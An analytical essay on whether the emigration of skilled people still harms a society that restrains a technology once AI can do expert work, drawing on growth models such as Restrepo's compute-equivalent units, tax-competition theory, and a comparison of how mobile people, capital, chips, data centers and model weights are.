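# Whether the loss of skilled people still weakens a restraining society once AI does expert work

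## Talent flight, technological restraint and the automation of expert work

Technological restraint is a society's lasting decision not to build, or not to use, a technology it could have. A standard argument against it is talent flight, the emigration of skilled people. A country or region that practices restraint while others do not (a restraining society) risks losing its experts to places that permit the work. This argument took shape when only people had expert skill. AI now does part of that work, so a restraining society may suffer less when its experts leave and more when it loses computing power, capital, data centers or access to AI models.

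A recent American decision shows the older problem. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a virus or other biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist a vaccine. For now, the ban does not cover privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

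A virologist who loses a grant this way can change subject, look for private money or go abroad, where employers are hiring. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that France's national research center, the CNRS, offers foreign researchers stable posts and generous funding through a program called Choose CNRS. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) cites a business coalition's count that more than half of American states have lost scientists to such programs, though no national total exists. The scientists in that article left because of funding cuts and political pressure, and none of this is evidence that the gain-of-function ban has driven anyone out. But a ban can drive scientists abroad. Times Higher Education's *Chilly climate freezes talent* reports that the stem-cell researcher Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge in 2001 as Washington restricted public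 funding of his field.

The government has to judge whether the ban is worth the virologists it may lose. Until recently, it had to estimate how many would leave, how good they were and what they would do for the countries they moved to. Now it must also consider how much of their permitted work AI could do at home, and whether a foreign laboratory with good AI would gain much by hiring them.

### The classic argument, step by step

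The current version of the talent-flight argument is that researchers and investors will move to wherever AI rules are lightest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must loosen their AI rules to stay ahead, treats this as an industry talking point, but the reasoning is older than AI and has five steps.

1. Restraint lowers the returns to skill. Specialists in the restricted field lose grants, pay or prospects.
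2. Some of them move to a place that permits the work.
3. The place that receives them gains what they know.
4. The restraining society falls behind in wealth or military strength.
5. It abandons its restraint, or a stronger rival ends it by force.

There is good evidence that the most skilled people are the most likely to move. *Global Talent and Economic Success* (Kerr, 2025) reports that about 5.4 percent of workers with a college education live abroad, while the figure for workers who finished only high school is 1.8 percent. Inventors are twice as likely as college-educated workers to migrate, and Nobel Prize winners are six times as likely. Skilled people also gather in a few places. Six American technology centers' share of patents rose from 11.3 percent in the late 1970s to 34.2 percent in 2015–19. Such clusters make their members more productive and attract more people, so a country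 that loses one may lose more than its members' individual contributions.

These figures cover migration in general, however, and a ban may not have the same effect. Some specialists stay and work on something else. In an older report in the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen American virologists described a retreat from sensitive experiments across their profession, and some had stopped proposing them. Specialists who want to leave also need a more permissive country to go to, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. Kerr notes that some countries of origin gain from their emigrants' networks, and from young people who study in the hope of leaving but then stay.

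A rival can pull ahead without receiving a single migrant, which complicates the argument that a restraining society declines because its rival gains skilled people. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026, ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, replied that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did. Its statement does not mention emigration. If ITIF is right, the United States would fall behind under a unilateral ban even if every researcher stayed, and talent flight would only widen the gap.

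The last step rests on a general claim about competition between societies. In a 1984 book on power in the history of civilization, Schmookler imagines a group of tribes in which all but one choose peace. Each threatened tribe can be destroyed, be absorbed by the conqueror, flee to some poor and remote place, or imitate the aggressor. A restraining society that imitates the aggressor gives up its restraint. Schmookler does not treat this pressure as the only force in history, and his parable begins with the exception that all the tribes can have peace if every one of them chooses it.

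That exception matters for AI because several recent proposals have rivals stop together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if the expected harm from losing control of the technology exceeds the value of getting it first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China would pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Such a pause lasts only while each side has time to respond if the other cheats, and that time shrinks as computing capacity grows. Talent flight is mainly a problem for a country that stops alone, because under a mutual pause an AI researcher who wanted to continue would have fewer places to go.

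### What changes when AI can do the work

Economists call any input to making goods and services a factor of production. Labor, land, machinery and capital are examples, and so is an expert's skill. A mobile factor here means any input that can move, or that someone can withhold, when a place's rules become unattractive. This definition lets the same analysis cover a virologist who emigrates from a country and an AI company that refuses to serve it.

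Compute is the computing capacity for training and running AI, and it depends on chips, electrical power and data centers. Model access means permission and the technical ability to use an AI model, on its owner's machines or one's own. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone with enough compute can run it without asking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses a wider definition that includes physical work, and in his model wages end up tied to the cost of the compute that could reproduce what a worker does.

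That amount of compute is the compute-equivalent of the person's skill. In principle, it measures the loss of an expert, but two things can keep the amount high. One is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with experts and which nobody has fully written down. A virologist's feel for when a cell culture has gone wrong is a likely example. The other is bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more expensive if output is to keep growing. Where a bottleneck still needs people, losing them does more harm than their number suggests.

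Steps 3 and 4 of the classic argument depend on the assumption that expertise exists only in people. A rival gains from an arriving expert to the extent that it could not have obtained the same skill otherwise, and the country of origin weakens to the extent that it cannot replace the skill it lost. If both can use AI with equivalent skill, the expert's move changes little for either.

Steps 1 and 2 concern pay and motives, and people will still move for better prospects in a world with capable AI. These steps depend on the assumption only indirectly, since a foreign employer will not pay a large premium for a skill it can buy more cheaply as a service. Step 5 does not depend on the assumption, because Schmookler's conqueror can draw its power from experts, data centers or anything else. Automation could therefore remove talent flight from the argument without changing the conclusion, with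 compute or capital replacing the departing expert as the source of power.

By December 2026, automation has gone far enough to make this a practical matter. AI systems do a large part of the work in some expert occupations, especially programming, although people still direct and check much of it. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The argument above depends on whether AI can do the job of the particular expert a country loses, such as a virologist, and not on whether Brockman is right.

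### Three forms of restraint

How much losing an expert harms a society also depends on what the society has given up. It may decline to build advanced AI but buy access to it, refuse both to build and to use it, or give up one dangerous capability, for example in biology, and use AI for everything else.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of halting AI, sets out an international plan that would restrict the training of new AI systems while letting people continue to use existing ones. States would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of compute and track chip production. A single country could also restrict training while allowing use. Its AI researchers would then have a reason to leave, but its doctors and engineers would have much less of one, because they could work with the same tools as their colleagues abroad.

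Most countries are already in roughly this position because they lack the means. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that the vast majority of nations cannot train or host the most advanced models, and that data centers in most of them lack the specialized chips even to run them. An open-weight model offers these countries limited protection, since permission to run it is of little use without the hardware. A society that restrains itself in this way is less vulnerable to emigration but more vulnerable to a foreign supplier halting sales.

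The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to AGI as defined above. Less capable AI would remain legal to use. The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements and export controls against superintelligent AI abroad, so its sponsors do not intend the country to stop alone.

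If the country did stop alone, the classic argument would keep most of its force. The country would have only human experts for work above the legal limit on AI, and it would have ruled out using AI to replace any who left. How many would leave is harder to predict. Those who left would compete with AI that does the same work, while the law would shield those who stayed, so some might earn more at home. Everyone who needs a lawyer or an engineer would pay higher fees as a result.

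The gain-of-function policy is a case of giving up one capability. It differs from a general ban on AI because the government may want fewer people to have the skill. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), nobody has made mirror bacteria, their creation is probably at least ten years away, and a scientific consensus about the danger is emerging that includes leading researchers in China. A team writing in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. An empty field would be a sign of damage under most bans, but here it is close to what the policy is meant to achieve.

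A specialist who retires or moves to another subject stops using the dangerous skill, but one who emigrates and continues the work may take it to a place with weaker controls. The home country loses little of value to itself, but the risk it tried to remove remains, and an epidemic that starts abroad can still reach it. This is presumably why the policy calls for a worldwide halt regardless of who funds the work.

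AI complicates this form of restraint in a way the classic argument did not account for. If a model can supply the know-how, the capability can survive after the last specialist retires. AI that makes it easy to replace skills after a harmful loss would then also make it harder to get rid of skills on purpose. The U.S. government's ban does not cover purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents with software, unless a foreign party on its list of concerns takes part. The ban does apply once someone proposes to make the agent with federal money. *The Closing Window* anticipates a stricter arrangement for AI systems that are themselves dangerous, in which authorities would either watch for prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons, or allow chips to run only approved models.

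### The two questions

Informed people disagree about whether a restraining society's AI development now suffers more from losing skilled people or from losing computing capacity. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, makes the case for people. He notes that companies have offered top researchers pay packages of more than $100 million, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model with modest computing resources, which he attributes mainly to the quality of its staff. When the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was asked how the administration would recruit the best AI talent, he talked mostly about electricians and the other workers who build data centers. Kraus considers that an evasion, but it would be a reasonable answer if buildings and power supply now held AI back more than a shortage of researchers did. *The Open-Weight Paradox*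 does put compute ahead of the other barriers, because large-scale training is not feasible without it.

Both sides can be right for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so progress can continue through one when the other is limited. Researchers develop the algorithms, so a country that attracts them can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the paper also warns that AI able to automate much of AI development could speed up the search for better algorithms. Compute would then begin to produce better algorithms too, which would weaken the argument for competing over researchers in AI, the field where that argument now looks strongest.

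The other question is whether a society that loses its experts can replace them with foreign AI. Besides a model that matches human experts on written tasks, the country needs either continuing access to that model or an open-weight model and the machines to run it. It also needs someone to do whatever part of the job depends on tacit knowledge or physical laboratory work, and probably a few people who know enough to notice when the model is wrong. The country could also lose the AI. Experts usually leave one at a time and over years, but the owner of a model, or the government with authority over that owner, could withdraw it from a whole country at once.

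## Economic models of what a departing expert is worth

Economists usually value a worker by how much output would be lost without that person. In most growth models, this value rises as the economy grows, because new machines and buildings need people to run them. Restrepo, a Yale economist, explains why it would stop rising once computers can do any job that people can, leaving pay tied to the cost of compute.

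The National Bureau of Economic Research still lists Restrepo's chapter as preliminary, and his latest draft is dated October 22, 2025. Its model has no borders or emigration, but it is easy to adapt by removing some experts and calculating how much output falls.

### How compute sets the value of skill

Restrepo divides everything an economy does into types of work and labels each one ω (omega). People can do the work, computers can do it, or both can share it:

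X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

Here X(ω) is the amount of work done, L(ω) is the number of people doing it and Q(ω) is the compute assigned to it. One person does one unit of work per period. α(ω) is the compute needed to do one unit in the same period, so it is high for work that is hard for computers and infinite for work they cannot do. A production function F turns the amounts of all types of work into total output, Y. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every type of work doubles output.

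The model assumes that the economy's total compute, Q, grows without limit and that AGI arrives, in the broad sense that α(ω) becomes finite for all work, including physical work that AI does by controlling machines.

A finite α(ω) can still be very large. Restrepo accepts that a therapist's human touch may be hard to reproduce, and he treats it as something that requires a lot of compute. In *Discussion*, their published comments on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this approach fits every worker. Their example is athletes, whom people watch because the athletes are human, which no amount of compute would replace. They add that the exception may matter little for growth, since an economy could grow indefinitely if AI could do enough of the other work.

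What happens next depends on which work is a bottleneck, meaning work that must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. Restrepo's likely examples include energy production, science and national security. All other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests hospitality, design, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

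Computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did an essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else. The job would become more and more valuable until it was worth using compute for it too. This differs from Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which trading countries specialize.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all work is a bottleneck. Multiplying the equation above by α(ω) then puts everything in units of compute:

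α(ω)X(ω) = Q(ω) + α(ω)L(ω)

A person doing work ω counts as α(ω) units of compute, because their work frees that much compute for other uses. The economy can shift compute between types of work, so output depends only on the sum of its compute and the compute-equivalent of its people. With constant returns to scale, output is proportional to this sum.

People add most where they save the most compute. For people with skill s, Restrepo calls this amount CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units. It is the highest α(ω) among the types of work they can do. If H(s) people have skill s, output is

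Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))

where Σ means adding up over all skills and A is the output that one unit of compute produces.

In many models of the economy before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive, so a shortage of either limits what the other can produce. In this model, their contributions are simply added together, so an expert contributes A × CEU(s) however many data centers the country has.

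That contribution is also the expert's wage. In a competitive market workers earn what they add to output, and an employer would rent compute before paying more. Both A and CEU(s) settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising with Q. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it pays less than A × CEU(s), since otherwise it would be worth automating. With all work a bottleneck, labor's share of income is

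Σ CEU(s)H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))

and it falls toward zero as Q grows.

Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a long time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a single human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Taken literally, these figures mean that the world's computers in 2023 matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, when there were eight billion people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined, which understates human capacity by a factor of billions.

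The comparison with brains may be misleading, however, because a computer can need far less computation than a brain for the same job. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that an arithmetic operation takes one step on a basic computer and probably the equivalent of billions in a brain. For work that is like arithmetic in this way, the computation needed to match an expert could be tiny, and AI could overtake people soon.

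The growth of compute is less certain than the model assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Specialized AI chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency stops improving, spending will have to rise in proportion to compute.

How the economy reaches the new regime also matters to a country losing experts. If automation is limited by compute, AI takes over a skill gradually and pay changes smoothly. If it is limited by algorithms, experts whose work AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium until a new algorithm can do the last of their tasks. In that case, their departure does the most damage shortly before automation makes it nearly harmless.

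### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a country has 100,000 experts, each equivalent to one unit of compute, and a unit of compute produces $200,000 a year. If 10,000 of the experts leave, the loss in Restrepo's model is $2 billion a year, regardless of how much compute the country has. As a share of output, the loss varies enormously with the amount of compute.

| Economy | Compute | Output before | Share of output lost |
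|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, little compute | 100,000 units | $40 billion | 5% |
| AGI, much compute | 9.9 million units | $2 trillion | 0.1% |
| Before AGI | None | Any amount | About 6.1% |

In the AGI economies, the share of capacity a country loses is the fraction of its experts who leave multiplied by the experts' share of total capacity. With 100,000 units of compute, experts supply half the capacity, so the country loses 5 percent of its capacity if 10 percent of them leave. With 9.9 million units, experts supply 1 percent, and the same departure rate reduces capacity by 0.1 percent.

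The bottom row uses a standard type of growth model in which output is proportional to expert labor raised to the power 0.6 and everything else stays fixed. When a tenth of the experts leave, output falls to 0.9^0.6, or about 93.9 percent, of its previous level.

AGI therefore gives a country little protection unless the country also has a lot of compute. A loss of 5 percent is not much better than 6.1 percent, and even the 5 percent figure depends on 100,000 units being enough to put some compute into every essential type of work. Otherwise, some experts are still irreplaceable and the loss could be larger.

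A restraining society that refuses AI, or has no compute and cannot rent any abroad, stays in the bottom row even if every other country has AGI. The same 10,000 people are then worth about 6 percent of output to the country they leave and 0.1 percent to a compute-rich country that takes them in. Talent flight can therefore remain a serious danger to the restraining society even after other countries stop gaining much from it.

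### Home country, host and migrant

The home country's loss, the host's gain and the migrant's own gain can differ widely, though arguments about talent flight often treat them as equal. To continue the example, suppose the home country has no AI and an output of $20 billion. If its 100,000 experts receive 60 percent of this, each earns $120,000. Ten thousand of them move to the country with 9.9 million units of compute, where each earns $200,000.

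The home country's output falls by about $1.2 billion, but the migrants were earning $1.2 billion, so the people who stay lose only about $25 million in total. However, a large amount of income shifts among those who stay. The remaining experts' pay rises by about 4 percent because they are scarcer, while the income of everyone who owns the other inputs falls by about 6 percent.

The host's output rises by $2 billion, all of which goes to the migrants as pay. Its existing residents gain nothing directly, because they could have rented 10,000 units of compute to do the same work at the same price. The migrants gain $80,000 each, or $800 million in all, so they have a strong reason to move even though the host has almost no reason to recruit them.

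Taxes change these results. At a 30 percent rate, the home government loses about $360 million a year in tax revenue from the migrants, and the host government gains $600 million. Experts also teach others and pass on ideas that their pay does not reflect. Historical studies of countries that dismissed their scientists have tried to measure such effects. If the effects are large, the people who stay lose much more than $25 million. A host country with abundant AI may gain less from these effects, since its own researchers can also learn from AI.

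Experts could also lose money by moving, since restraint protects them from competition with AI. If the home country's output were $40 billion, its experts would earn $240,000 and moving would cost them $40,000 a year. They may still leave to do work that the law forbids at home, but not for higher pay.

### Scientists and AI researchers

Scientific work creates knowledge that makes later production more efficient, so the loss of a scientist can keep growing after the departure. Restrepo covers this in an extension of his model. Output becomes Y = Z × F, where Z is the level of technology, and both people and compute can do the research that raises Z. Ideas become harder to find as technology advances, at a rate measured by the number β. In the long run, Z is proportional to

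(λQ + Σ CEU(s)H(s))^(1/β)

where λ is the share of compute devoted to science and the sum now covers only scientists.

Compute then raises output in two ways, by doing production work and by improving technology. If compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β), so output grows explosively only if compute does. If β is 2, a value chosen for illustration, 20 percent annual growth in compute gives 10 percent growth in technology and 30 percent in output.

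If only people can do research and a tenth of a country's scientists leave for good, a β of 2 means that its technology will eventually be about 5 percent below where it would have been. If scientists supply one percent of research capacity and compute supplies the rest, the shortfall is about 0.05 percent. Both figures assume that the country invents everything for itself. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so they would lose less, but a restraining society that also refuses foreign inventions would not have this protection.

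AI researchers are a special case because they can make the improvements in algorithms that Restrepo takes as given. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. A researcher who finds such an improvement makes every chip that runs it more productive, which can be worth far more than the compute an AI would need to do that researcher's daily work. How much a host country gains depends on how long it can keep the discovery from spreading and whether its AI would soon have made the same discovery.

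### The no-AGI zone

A thought experiment by Restrepo comes close to describing a restraining society. A small, representative group of workers withdraws into a zone without AGI and produces things as people did before. With constant returns to scale, the group can earn what it would have earned in the old economy. The economy outside loses output worth the group's wages under AGI. Competitive markets already make total output as large as possible, so this loss must be at least as large as what the zone produces. Total wages under AGI are therefore at least as high as they were before it.

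Restrepo uses this to show that AGI cannot make workers poorer as a group. By the same argument, a restraining society can keep its old standard of living no matter how fast its neighbors grow, so it falls behind only in comparison with them. But average pay is at least as high outside that society, and probably higher, so its members have a reason to leave.

An average can hide large differences between skills. People whose work takes AI little computing power earn more inside the zone, while those whose work takes a great deal earn more outside. If the second group leaves, the zone no longer has the same mix of skills and cannot go on producing as before. A zone can lose a tenth of the workers in every occupation without changing the incomes of those who stay, but losing a tenth of its surgeons alone is much worse for the remaining patients.

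The argument also fails if the zone needs land, energy or other scarce resources that the AGI economy also uses. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of such resources. He also shows that the combined total of wages and returns to land and similar resources would still rise. That helps people who own land more than people who rent it.

Suppose a zone spends a tenth of its output on imported energy and substitutes labor for energy in the standard way. If outside demand doubles the energy price, workers' incomes fall by about 7 percent. A tenfold increase would cut them by about 23 percent. Unlike a zone inside a larger economy, a country can reserve its land and power for its own people, but it loses this advantage if it imports fuel or lets foreign data centers bid for its electricity.

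The comparison with a world before AGI also doesn't quite match the choice a country faces today. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers might gain from the whole transition to full automation and still lose from the part that remains. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, with a fixed amount of capital, wages rise as automation begins because people can concentrate on the work that machines cannot do. Wages later fall, and under full automation they return to their starting level. Workers therefore earn more in a country that stops near the peak than in one that automates fully.

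Korinek and Suh then consider a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In a scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in 20 years, the government lets automation proceed freely for 14 years and then slows it down. Wages keep growing, whereas in the unrestricted economy they collapse. The country loses little output at first but eventually gives up nearly everything it could have produced. Workers would then want to move into the restraining society, and owners of capital would want to move their money out.

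A country that stops automating too early forgoes gains that its workers would have shared. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. The country would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth through 2023, leaving productivity at roughly half its actual level. The estimate depends on a measure of past automation obtained by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". The loss falls to 57 percent if different types of work are even harder to substitute for one another than they assume. Even so, the estimate suggests that a general freeze on automation would give skilled people a growing reason to emigrate, while a ban on one dangerous technology might not.

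### Models in which people stay scarce

In Restrepo's model, departing experts lose their importance because compute can eventually do all the essential work. Several economists have studied what happens if compute cannot do all of it, or if the economy runs short of something other than intelligence.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. Automation advances from simple tasks to complex ones. If human tasks can only be so complex, perhaps because the brain has finite capacity, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If there is no limit, people always have something left to do, and wages can rise forever as long as enough complex tasks remain. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, unending wage growth requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink by less than 18 percent a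 year. In their business-as-usual scenario, it shrinks by one percent a year.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if workers differ in how complex a task they can do, an ever-smaller group at the top can earn ever-higher pay while everyone else's wages fall to the level set by machines. Talent flight would then involve fewer people, but each would matter more. A country could lose most of its engineers with little harm and still suffer badly from losing a few hundred who can do what AI cannot. Those few hundred would also receive the best offers from abroad.

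A shortage of natural resources weakens this result. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output. Even with an endless supply of harder tasks, wages then peak after about 10 years and people lose their scarcity value after about 25. If a restraining society owned such resources, they would be worth more to the rest of the world than its emigrants.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, expect physical work to be the lasting constraint. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector, which needs bodies, machines or a person on site. The two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. As AI becomes abundant, extra intelligence adds less and less, which they call intelligence saturation,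 and workers move into physical jobs.

Kording and Marinescu's physical sector includes much expert work, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court. On this account, a country with plenty of AI could do without its programmers and analysts but would still need its surgeons and laboratory scientists. More hospitals and laboratories would raise the pay of people in physical jobs and give them a reason to stay. They also find that slowing automation costs less when intelligence saturates, which makes restraint easier to afford.

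Kording and Marinescu's evidence for saturation is weaker than their reasoning. They cite Danish records in which workers using chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and an American survey from 2024 that implies a saving of 1.4 percent across all workers. Those results describe early chatbots, so they are poor evidence about AI that can complete whole projects. Physical work could also become easier to automate if robots improve faster than Kording and Marinescu expect.

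Jones and Tonetti treat all tasks, physical and mental, as weak links, meaning that the economy needs every one of them and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.3. If AI then took over half of all paid labor, or a third of American output, and did it with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

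A few tasks that still need people can hold back the whole economy. If AI did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity but could never do the rest, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. If AI eventually did all the tasks, growth would explode. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these constraints.

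Weak links can make losing skilled people more damaging than it was before AI. When machines do everything else in unlimited amounts, output becomes proportional to the number of people doing the remaining work. If 10,000 out of 100,000 such people leave, output falls by 10 percent, compared with about 6.1 percent in the example before AGI and 0.1 percent in Restrepo's compute-rich country. The people who stay can earn as much as before, because they share a smaller total among fewer workers, but the country has a tenth less to spend on defense or anything else.

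That calculation assumes that the remaining workers can fill in for those who left. If they cannot, losing a small group of specialists could do much greater damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can be very damaging. He is writing about the misuse of AI, but the point also applies to the only team in a country that can keep its power grid running. He also thinks people still have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing. If he is right, a country with plenty of compute would still need to keep the scientists who are good at choosing hypotheses.

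## Theory of exit: people, capital, chips, data centers and models compared

Restraint can drive away a factor of production only if the factor can move, and the loss matters only if the factor is valuable. A hydroelectric dam is valuable but cannot be moved. If a cheap AI model can do a translator's work, the economy loses little when the translator leaves. If Restrepo's model is right, AI shifts value from many kinds of expert to compute. That shift makes restraint safer only if compute, and whatever else a country needs to use AI, is harder to move than people.

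Economists have studied exit mainly through taxes. A tax and a ban both reduce what an owner can earn in one place but not elsewhere, so much of the theory also applies to bans. The main difference is that a ban brings in no revenue.

### Who pays when capital can leave

Gordon and Hines (2002), in *International Taxation*, set out the standard result for a country too small to influence world prices or interest rates. Investors can earn a return r* anywhere else. If the country imposes a yearly cost τ on each dollar of capital, they keep investing there only if capital earns r* + τ before the cost. Firms cannot raise their prices, because imports compete with their products, so wages have to fall instead:

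dw/dτ = −K/L

Here w is the wage and K/L is the amount of capital per worker. The more capital people work with, the more they lose.

Suppose each worker uses $200,000 of capital and produces $60,000 a year. Investors can earn 10 percent abroad, so $20,000 goes to them and $40,000 to the worker. A new restriction costs investors 2 percent of their capital each year. In a standard model where capital receives a third of output, they withdraw about 24 percent of their capital, at which point the rest earns 12 percent. The wage drops to roughly $36,500. Investors still earn 10 percent after the cost, so they lose nothing in the long run.

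If the restriction is a tax, the government collects about $3,040 per worker. Even if it gave all of this money to workers, they would still be about $440 a year worse off. Gordon and Hines conclude that even a government that cares only about workers should tax wages directly and leave capital alone. If the restriction is a ban, workers lose the whole $3,490, and a government that objects to the technology itself has no alternative equivalent to the wage tax.

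Wildasin (2021), in *Open Economy Public Finance*, shows that the same reasoning covers any mobile factor, including skilled labor. If highly skilled workers can leave and others cannot, heavy taxes on the first group end up hurting the second. Wildasin's account also suggests that the pressure to abandon restraint would come from those who cannot leave, because they bear the consequences, while people who own something mobile have little reason to fight a local rule they can escape.

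Automation could make the effect far stronger. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5 percent. If capital received all the rest, the same 2 percent cost would drive out about 97 percent of a country's capital in the model above, because almost nothing immobile would be left to absorb the cost. With capital's share at two-thirds, 42 percent would leave. These figures assume that capital moves without friction and are much too high as forecasts, but they show how the danger grows as labor's share shrinks.

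In practice capital moves less freely than this. Gordon and Hines note that wealthy countries tax corporate income at high rates, that people hold mostly domestic shares and that a country's savings tend to stay at home. One explanation is that multinational companies own know-how that earns unusually high returns abroad, so a host country can take some of the profit without driving them out. A restriction in an economy as large as the United States or China would also change returns everywhere, and Wildasin finds that the immobile residents of a large economy can even gain from a modest tax on mobile capital.

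The breadth of the restriction probably matters more than either. A ban on using AI at all would lower returns in nearly every industry, while a ban on one kind of virus experiment raises costs for a few laboratories and leaves returns on the country's other capital unchanged.

### Six factors compared

Trammell and Patel consider capital more mobile than labor because people care much more about where they live than about where their money is. They expect full automation to widen the difference. A factory that needs no skilled workers can operate almost anywhere, perhaps eventually in international waters or in space. Faster growth also lets investors shift their wealth sooner, since owners mostly move equipment by building the next machine in another country. If an investor starts with equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment into one, having twice as much there takes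 around a decade at a 5 percent return and a year at a 100 percent return.

The table below applies the same questions to the factors a restraining society might lose.

| Factor | How fast it can leave | Cost of leaving | Who can stop it | Does the place lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Months or years, usually one household at a time | High for the person: family, language, colleagues | The destination, by refusing a visa; a free country seldom stops its own citizens | Yes, apart from what they taught others |
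| Financial capital | Days if liquid; years if already in equipment | Low if liquid | The home government, through capital controls | Yes |
| Chips | Weeks | Shipping, reinstallation and lost running time | Customs at home; foreign governments with export controls | Yes |
| Built data centers | Never, apart from their contents | Most of the value of the site | Nobody needs to | No, but they lose value without new chips |
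| Model weights | Minutes or hours | Almost nothing | The owner's security staff, until a copy gets out | No, unless the owner deletes the original |
| Access to hosted models | At once | Lost sales for the provider | The provider or its government | Yes, though nothing has moved |

Wildasin points out that capital controls and immigration rules help determine how mobile a factor is. He cites English poor relief in the 17th century, when parishes that treated the poor generously attracted more of them and Parliament responded by restricting migration. A restraining society could restrict the movement of machines with far less harm, because stopping a shipment of chips at customs does not violate anyone's right to leave.

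The people who remain valuable after automation may also be less mobile than the average AI researcher. A surgeon who moves abroad needs a local license and usually the local language, while a programmer often needs neither. Kording and Marinescu expect physical work to become the bottleneck. If licensed work does too, the experts a country most needs will be among those who find it hardest to leave.

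### Weights and hosted access

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are stored as files, and copying one terabyte of them takes about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying leaves the original in place, so a country whose AI company moves abroad could in principle keep a working copy of everything the company had built. To do so, its government would need the legal power to stop the company from deleting its files before it left. The country would still lose the company's future models, and its copy would become outdated as other countries' models improved.

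Copying makes it harder for a society to eliminate a dangerous capability. An emigrating virologist can work in only one laboratory at a time, but a model with the same knowledge can run in thousands of places, and no later law can recall the copies.

Know-how spreads even when a model's weights stay secret. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) lists several routes. Customers who pay for access to a model can train their own models on its answers. Foreign engineers can take apart the chips and robots they buy. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of performance against computing time, which gave competitors a strong hint about how to build such a model. A restraining society that continues to study and use foreign technology can benefit from these routes without recruiting anyone.

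A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that leaks and spying will decline sharply once AI does the research, because no human will know the important secrets. If this speculation is right, it also weakens the classic talent-flight argument, because a country could hire its rival's best researchers and learn very little from them.

Hosted access differs from everything else in the table because a provider can cut off a country, restore access the next day and then threaten to withdraw it again. This makes access useful for coercion in a way that emigration is not, since nobody controls a country's experts as a group.

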